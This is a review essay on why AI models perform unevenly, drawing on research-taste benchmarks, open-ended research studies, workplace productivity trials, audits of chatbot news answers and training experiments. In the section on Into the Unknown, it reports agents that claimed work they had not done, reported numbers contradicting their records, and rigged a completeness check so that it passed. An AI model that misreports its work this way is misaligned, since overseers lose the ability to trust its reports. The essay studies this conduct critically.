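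The successful attempts mostly combined known techniques. Claude Fable 5 searched the literature, classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the field. The experts' submissions had none either; 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. Combining known techniques well may be enough to succeed at these tasks, so the absence of inventions doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts.

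Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers, which makes it easy to mistake luck for progress.

### Choosing an experiment after reading a paper

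*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) gave each of six models seven recent papers on language technology, with their code but no suggestion of what to study. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies. It set a threshold for each result to pass, estimated the chance of passing and ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved to be pursued. Other agents then tried to run all the experiments, including those ranked last.

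Three AI models audited the results, and two of them had searched for similar earlier work before the experiments ran. The auditors rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. The models that proposed experiments often had the same idea. On one paper about faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams.

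The models' rankings were much less impressive than their proposals. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first would have done about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15). In 47% of cases, the model's first choice was the experiment it had written first, and models tended to write the obvious ones first. An obvious experiment can still be worth running, but these rankings show little sign that the models separately judged which experiment was best.

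The agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the average pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well after seeing only the paper and the five written plans, so the agent's own search of the literature and code gave it no measurable advantage.

The models set their own pass thresholds, so a high pass rate does not show that their experiments were good. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required stronger statistical evidence, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the two OpenAI models proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. About half of the sound experiments that did not pass were still informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis.

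All these labels come from models, and two of the three auditors were also being tested. The auditors saw the results before judging and tended to favour obvious experiments, so a model could match their favourite by choosing an obvious one. No human researchers made proposals or rankings, so rTaste can't show whether people would choose better.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, had it write its own paper, and asked researchers who wrote the original to review the result. They did this for two papers, one on how to describe and control a language model's personas (its different characters and styles) and one on detecting when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was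 built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for model use on each paper, plus a separate GPU budget.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The human team fixed a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

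The logs show which decisions went wrong:

- The agents tested their ideas on data that were too weak to settle anything, such as a handful of personality traits they had picked themselves or artificial changes to a dataset.
- They stopped exploring too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had about 110 hours left.
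- They drew conclusions that were too broad. After a few detection signals had failed, the second agent argued that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but neither agent started again.
- They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and in one review it called the chosen traits "hand-picked". So the agents had useful criticism but treated the most serious problems like the minor ones. This resembles the models that correctly judged a question to be open and then made it sound answered. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

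Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had worked for months, and the study did not test what people would produce in six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that their co-authors disagree about whether the failures show a lack of creativity or of reasoning. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did better at finding a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days, ran its main experiments too late and again made no new contribution.

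### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

Reviewers can also misjudge an idea because they have not seen it fail. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet above those written by human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people, to researchers who carried them out. Each project took 103 hours on average and ended in a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

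| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | AI ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas went from leading to slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, this final difference could be due to chance.

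The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that it hardly beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked an important comparison. Some AI ideas also called for more work than a small project could do. The first reviewers were impressed by one idea that called for native speakers to judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used an automatic grader instead. In total, researchers replaced a human assessment in this way for six AI ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the result, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the drop.

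Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. That is a problem for any test based on opinions of unexecuted ideas, including the expert preferences in TASTE. However, the ideas in Si and colleagues' study were all about prompting language models, and the AI-written ones came from a 2024 model. The experiments in *rTaste* came from 2026 models, but there were no human ideas for comparison, so they can't show whether the gap has closed.

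Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of expert work. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, tried a cheaper approach, measuring how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a later paper. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the idea and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which knows the paper, picks the answer. An answer with probability p costs

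−log₂ p bits

so one that the model considered 25% likely costs 2 bits. If a model reaches the idea at a total cost of K bits, its chance of reaching it without help is at least 2^(−K).

For 87 papers from May to September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees only about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of producing a given idea unaided. A researcher who has plenty of good ideas might also be very unlikely to have that particular one. Wen and colleagues intend the number of bits for comparing models, and they warn against treating it as a threshold that models must reach before they can have good ideas of their own. The measure also depends on a model's judgment of whether the ideas matched.

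### Do models really do worse on open problems?

Together, these studies suggest that models are strong on fixed problems and weaker on open ones. But the studies used different models, fields and graders. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, which is older than the model that beat the experts.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. They set each project's direction and the conditions a good paper had to meet. Nine agents saw these conditions, designed and ran the work on a computer, and wrote 135 papers. None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check. For instance, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed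 work that the agent had not done.

Several models took part in both this study and *TasteVal*, so the same model's results can be compared.

| Model | Efficiency on fixed problems (best expert = 1) | Final score on fixed problems (best expert = 1) | Follow-up papers that passed the honesty check | Follow-up papers that met all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 4 of 15 | 0 |
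| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 | 6 of 15 | 0 |

Weaker models facing the open problems therefore don't fully explain the contrast. The contrast also doesn't seem to depend on one kind of grader. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers, including its own, which is a reason to distrust the high marks it gave itself. But human experts graded the shadow evaluations and were just as negative.

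The evidence across fields is less complete. Agents failed at open projects in physics, chemistry and AI research, but the fixed problems in *TasteVal* were all about machine learning. The proofs of famous conjectures show that models can also do very well on fixed problems in mathematics. None of these studies compares fixed and open problems within physics or chemistry.

The two kinds of study also measure success differently. *TasteVal* compares models with people on a continuous scale. *Into the Unknown* had no human scientists attempt its projects, and it fails a paper that misses even one condition. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions on the content and completeness of its papers. Some failures also reflected poor record-keeping more than poor research judgement. In 128 of the 135 papers, required files or records, such as a dated plan or training logs, were missing or inadequate,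 whereas 83 missed the scientific targets. The zeros therefore exaggerate how far the models are from useful work, though the false claims are still serious.

When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code on the fixed problems, its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84), so having to write the code does not explain the contrast.

The rules about stopping probably matter more. In *TasteVal*, a model had to continue until its budget ran out. In the other two studies, it could decide that it had finished, and many attempts went wrong at that point. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four of its planned experiments out of its schedule. It then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check showed that all 41 experiments were done. In 34 attempts,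 the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. Lack of time doesn't explain this, because there was no time limit and an agent that stopped early could resume up to five times.

Fixed problems also provide a score after each experiment, so a model can correct a bad decision before it does much harm. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the way it was calculated on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had seen their scores. But this is the most direct evidence available, because the models and tasks stayed the same. It suggests that part of the models' weakness on open problems comes from having to judge progress without a score.

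None of these studies tests the bigger choice of which problem to work on, since people always chose the problem or at least the paper to start from. Jaffe and Sherburn say their benchmark doesn't measure how well a model picks problems worth solving. Kanke notes that AI companies don't seem to have handed this decision to models either, citing a 2026 risk assessment that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas at four companies.

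## People using the models: workplace trials and records

At work, people choose which tasks to give a model and whether to accept its output. They can avoid its weak areas only if they know what those are, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that they often don't.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

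Some of the consultants were given 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, such as proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher.

The others advised an invented clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. Interviews with company insiders included details that changed how to read the spreadsheet, which seemed to contain the answer on its own. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction. Graders gave higher marks to the written recommendations of people who had used GPT-4, even when the chosen brand was wrong.

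The researchers picked the clothing case because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often consultants face such tasks. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a 2026 model might well read the interviews correctly. The more lasting result is that trained professionals did worse with a model's help than without it on a kind of problem they knew well.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

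*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The participants were 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code is public, and they had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

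The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
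| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI, but after finishing all 246 tasks they still believed it had made them faster. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they believed they had.

In earlier experiments, AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they spent time reading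 and rejecting code that they then had to write themselves.

Developers defined each task before the coin flip. This matters because AI can increase the amount of code or the number of changes without getting more done, and counting either would have made that increase look like progress.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), though both intervals include zero.

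METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 12.5%, and if they keep out all four, it will measure no saving.

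METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, struggled to say how long a task had taken. The second trial is therefore weak evidence about the size of any gain, though METR thinks developers were probably getting more out of AI by early 2026 than a year before.

For its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, which was to make a model-training program run faster in eight hours of active work. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

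This design prevents people from holding back tasks and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But it compares two models with each other, not with working without AI. It also uses a task with a clear score, the program's running time, which is the kind of task models do best. The 1.8 figure may not apply to work in which people first have to decide what counts as an improvement.

### Faster work on less valuable tasks

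Someone can work much faster with AI and still gain little if the extra work isn't worth much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. At the median, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded.

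METR suspects that AI draws people towards tasks it has made quick. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, when doing it by hand would have taken far longer. The time saved looks enormous, but without AI the researcher would probably not have built the dashboard, and the project might have been no worse off. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its estimates of how long engineers' AI-assisted code would have taken without AI, and treats them as an upper limit on the time saved. If METR is right, some of the poor choice of tasks comes from the people using the models.

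These are people's own estimates, and METR's trial had shown how wrong such estimates can be. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could inspect published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

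### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records together. A pull request is a developer's request for colleagues to add changes to the main project. A release is a packaged version for users.

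| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. In four large app stores and software sites, Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users.

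Demirer and colleagues explain this with a bottleneck. AI writes code quickly, but people still review it and decide when to release it, and they have not sped up by nearly as much. How much a bottleneck limits output depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The paper estimates it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output is

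Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort, both set to 1 before AI. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to just 1.26. But if human effort doubled as well, Y would reach 2.27.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The 0.25 comes from the same shrinking effects that the bottleneck is supposed to explain, so it isn't separate evidence. AI may also lead developers to write longer code or split their work into more commits, which would make the 180% an overstatement of how much more they did. Some may use AI for personal projects they never meant to release, and each release may now contain more than it used to. Developers could also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The paper deals with this last problem fairly well by matching developers on their earlier activity and checking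 that tools without AI don't produce the same pattern.

Even if there is a bottleneck, the study doesn't show where it is. Reviewers may be short of time, teams may lack ideas worth building, or good new apps may take a while to find their users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are good but slow to find users or, the simpler explanation, just poor. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen teams extra reviewers and see whether they released more. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI might have had a different effect.

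A separate study of programmers hints that judgement matters. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimate that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. They may be better at spotting bad code or knowing what to ask for. But experience brings many other advantages that could also explain the difference, and it is not enough by itself, since METR's very experienced developers got slower.

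### Trusting an answer because it sounds right

The consultants who chose the wrong brand had a persuasive text in front of them. Several experiments have tested whether a model's wording affects how much people believe its answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

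In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to such warnings. The 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from an invented AI search engine. When its answers opened with a phrase like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

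Stated doubt therefore helps if the model expresses it about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Many models give nearly the same confidence to right and wrong answers. If such a model started every answer with "I'm not sure", people would trust all its answers less and be no better at finding the bad ones. After a while they would probably stop reading the warning.

Both experiments used short questions and models that are now old, and the participants had nothing at stake. Evidence from real work is more limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers who reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey doesn't show whether trust made people careless or whether they sensibly checked less on easy tasks, where they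 had good reason to trust the AI.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A person who overrules an AI can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as a model can when it revises its own work. But as Margondai and colleagues point out, most of these experiments predate the leading language models, many used simple classifiers, and their results varied enormously. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a lawyer or a programmer will do with a 2026 model.

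People could also lose the skills they need to catch a model's errors. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 doctors who had begun to use AI that marks suspicious spots on a screen during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect the result, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly decline. The finding so far justifies concern and a better study, but it involves a much narrower kind of AI than a language model.

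### Errors that reached courts and news readers

People using AI models at work sometimes miss the models' confident errors. In the best-known early case, from 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of cases in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases.

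That number can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. Five hundred bad filings would be 0.05% of a million but 5% of 10,000. The database also misses every invented citation that no one noticed. It can grow because models make more mistakes, because more lawyers use them, or because judges have learned what to look for, and the last two reasons are probably important. The cases do show that professionals with a duty to check citations sometimes don't, even though looking up whether a decision exists takes only a few minutes.

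Audits of news answers are more informative because they start from a fixed set of questions. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of chatbots' answers about the news had significant problems. The BBC asked four chatbots 100 questions and had journalists mark the answers. About a fifth of the answers that cited BBC material introduced a factual error, and about one in eight quotations attributed to BBC articles had been changed or was not in the article. These figures have different denominators (all answers, answers citing the BBC, and quotations), so they can't be added or compared directly.

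The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC repeated the exercise on a larger scale in mid-2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four products. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31% and a major accuracy problem in 20%. An answer could count towards the 45% because it gave no proper source or left out context, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false.

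The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since chatbots compete with them for readers, and their journalists knew they were marking AI answers. The audits also lack a human comparison, such as the same journalists marking news summaries written by people. The audited products are now more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better. Even so, a major inaccuracy in one answer out of five is a lot for a task that mostly consists of finding a recent article and reporting it correctly.

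### Who sets the agenda inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models more intensively than almost anyone else, so they are a good place to look for models that choose research problems. They do report that AI makes their research faster. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

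METR read the private version and interviewed about 15 employees during an 11-week investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't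 check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

The work can go twice as fast even if researchers choose every problem and agents write the code and run the experiments. Most of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so readers can infer little from it about whether the company has become better at finding good questions.

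Kanke cites a risk assessment from earlier in 2026 that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas, but companies may have changed their practice since. The lack of evidence also does not show that agents have no such role, because it is hard to tell who set an agenda. A researcher who asks a model for 20 ideas and pursues three of them has formally set the agenda, but the model supplied the options. To find out how much models already influence the choice of projects, a company would have to record whether a person or a model first proposed each one, which proposals it turned down and how the chosen ones worked out.

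## Explanations of why abilities are uneven

Researchers have proposed several causes of AI models' uneven abilities: the rewards used in training, gaps in the training data, human skills that people rarely write down, and the way models process images. All of these could contribute at once, and each explains some failures better than others.

### Skills that a program can grade

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, then calculates for each answer

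A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, where A is an answer's score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The steps that led to the right answers become more common, including general habits such as checking a calculation. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the problem.

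Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says this kind of practice requires that a model can restart the task, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt graded automatically. Code that has to pass a set of tests meets all three conditions, but a letter of condolence does not meet the third. Karpathy concludes in his review of 2025 (excerpted in hsu.cy, 2025) that models "spike" in capability near tasks that meet these conditions.

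This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the tasks that models fail are easy to check. Google's exam of easy questions has an answer key, and a program can draw a clock and grade a model's reading of it, yet models have made mistakes on both. A MarketNews summary of a later interview with Karpathy adds that companies must also choose to train the skill. Its example is GPT-4's improvement at chess, which may have come more from extra chess games in the training data than from general progress. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because anyone can explain a weak skill by saying that companies neglected it.

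### How far the training carries over

If checkable rewards cause jaggedness, they should do little for tasks that nobody can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score whole answers.

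The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a comparison model's, in two tests of open-ended requests.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
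| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers did improve responses to open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval, the improvement was 45% as large as the one from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. But more of this training didn't help. Another 4B model, trained on 46 times as many questions with answer keys, scored almost the same as the first (30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard).

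More surprisingly, the model that practised only on chat requests, and never saw an answer key, did about as well on mathematics problems as the one that practised on them. The model trained on mathematics had a small advantage only on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%). So at this scale, most of the gain in mathematics did not require checkable rewards, although mathematics is a skill these rewards are supposed to favour. Checkable rewards may matter more for frontier models, which train for far longer and on harder problems.

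Yin and colleagues also found the pattern in an 8B model, but they didn't test models that reason at length before answering. The size of the gap in open-ended quality also depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers, the AlpacaEval gap between chat training and training on checked mathematics shrank from 31 points to 13.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One was rewarded for correct answers, and the other learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Both improved greatly at mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% for the rewarded copy but fell to 21.1% for the one trained by imitation. When a model is good at mathematics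 but poor at ordinary conversation, the cause may therefore be training by imitation rather than training with rewards.

The gains from rewards did shrink as the tests became less like mathematics. They averaged 26 points on mathematics tests, 21 on other reasoning tests and less than 8 on tests that need little reasoning. Instruction-following barely improved, from 69.2% to 70.0%. These two experiments support a weaker version of Karpathy's explanation, in which checkable rewards improve most skills, but some much more than others.

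### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

A model can also fail because its training data contained almost no cases like the one it faces. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model and the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a string of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

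The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

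Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none (the chance of even one is about 28%). Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, but such boards appeared only as the result of a long list of moves and were never written out at the start. The model had apparently learned how solutions usually continue, which is enough for nearly every random board, without learning a rule that works for every board.

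If frontier models fail for the same reason, their errors should depend on how rare a case is in the data, not on how hard people find it. Errors on the famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues made trivial fit this well, since the original versions are common in print and the trivial ones are not. The clock experiment that Stanford HAI describes also fits, since training did not help with unusual dials. It is less clear why 15 of 18 models failed one prompt in the Google exam but mostly passed three close variants, which were presumably about as rare.

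The demonstration is limited because its model was trained only on scrambled puzzles. A frontier model's training data include many easy questions, and developers who discover a gap can add examples to fill it. Outsiders usually can't search those data, so they can seldom confirm that a question was rare in them.

### Abilities that people don't write down

More text will not fill a gap in a model's abilities if people never write down what is missing. Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that shape what people do but are hard to infer from the results. People monitor their own work in private, an insight happens only once, and much social reasoning happens in unrecorded conversations. A published program, for example, shows little of how its author noticed that the first design was failing and switched to another.

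Benchmarks also tend to miss these abilities. The launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 together reported results on 37 benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues had a model classify these benchmarks, and it placed most in a middle tier of skills such as planning and logical reasoning. The researchers name only two clear exceptions, one that requires finding unfamiliar rules and one that requires cooperating with customers.

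Mineault and colleagues take their numerical evidence from long tasks, measuring length by the time a person needs. If someone completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, they will complete tasks of about three hours half the time. With the same success rate on one-hour tasks, the estimated length is about five hours for leading models since GPT-4 and 25 hours for people. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that a model completes half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but it stayed roughly five times the length that the model completes 80% of the time. The researchers infer that models now make fewer mistakes per step but have not become better at what lets people keep going on long tasks, such as recovering from mistakes.

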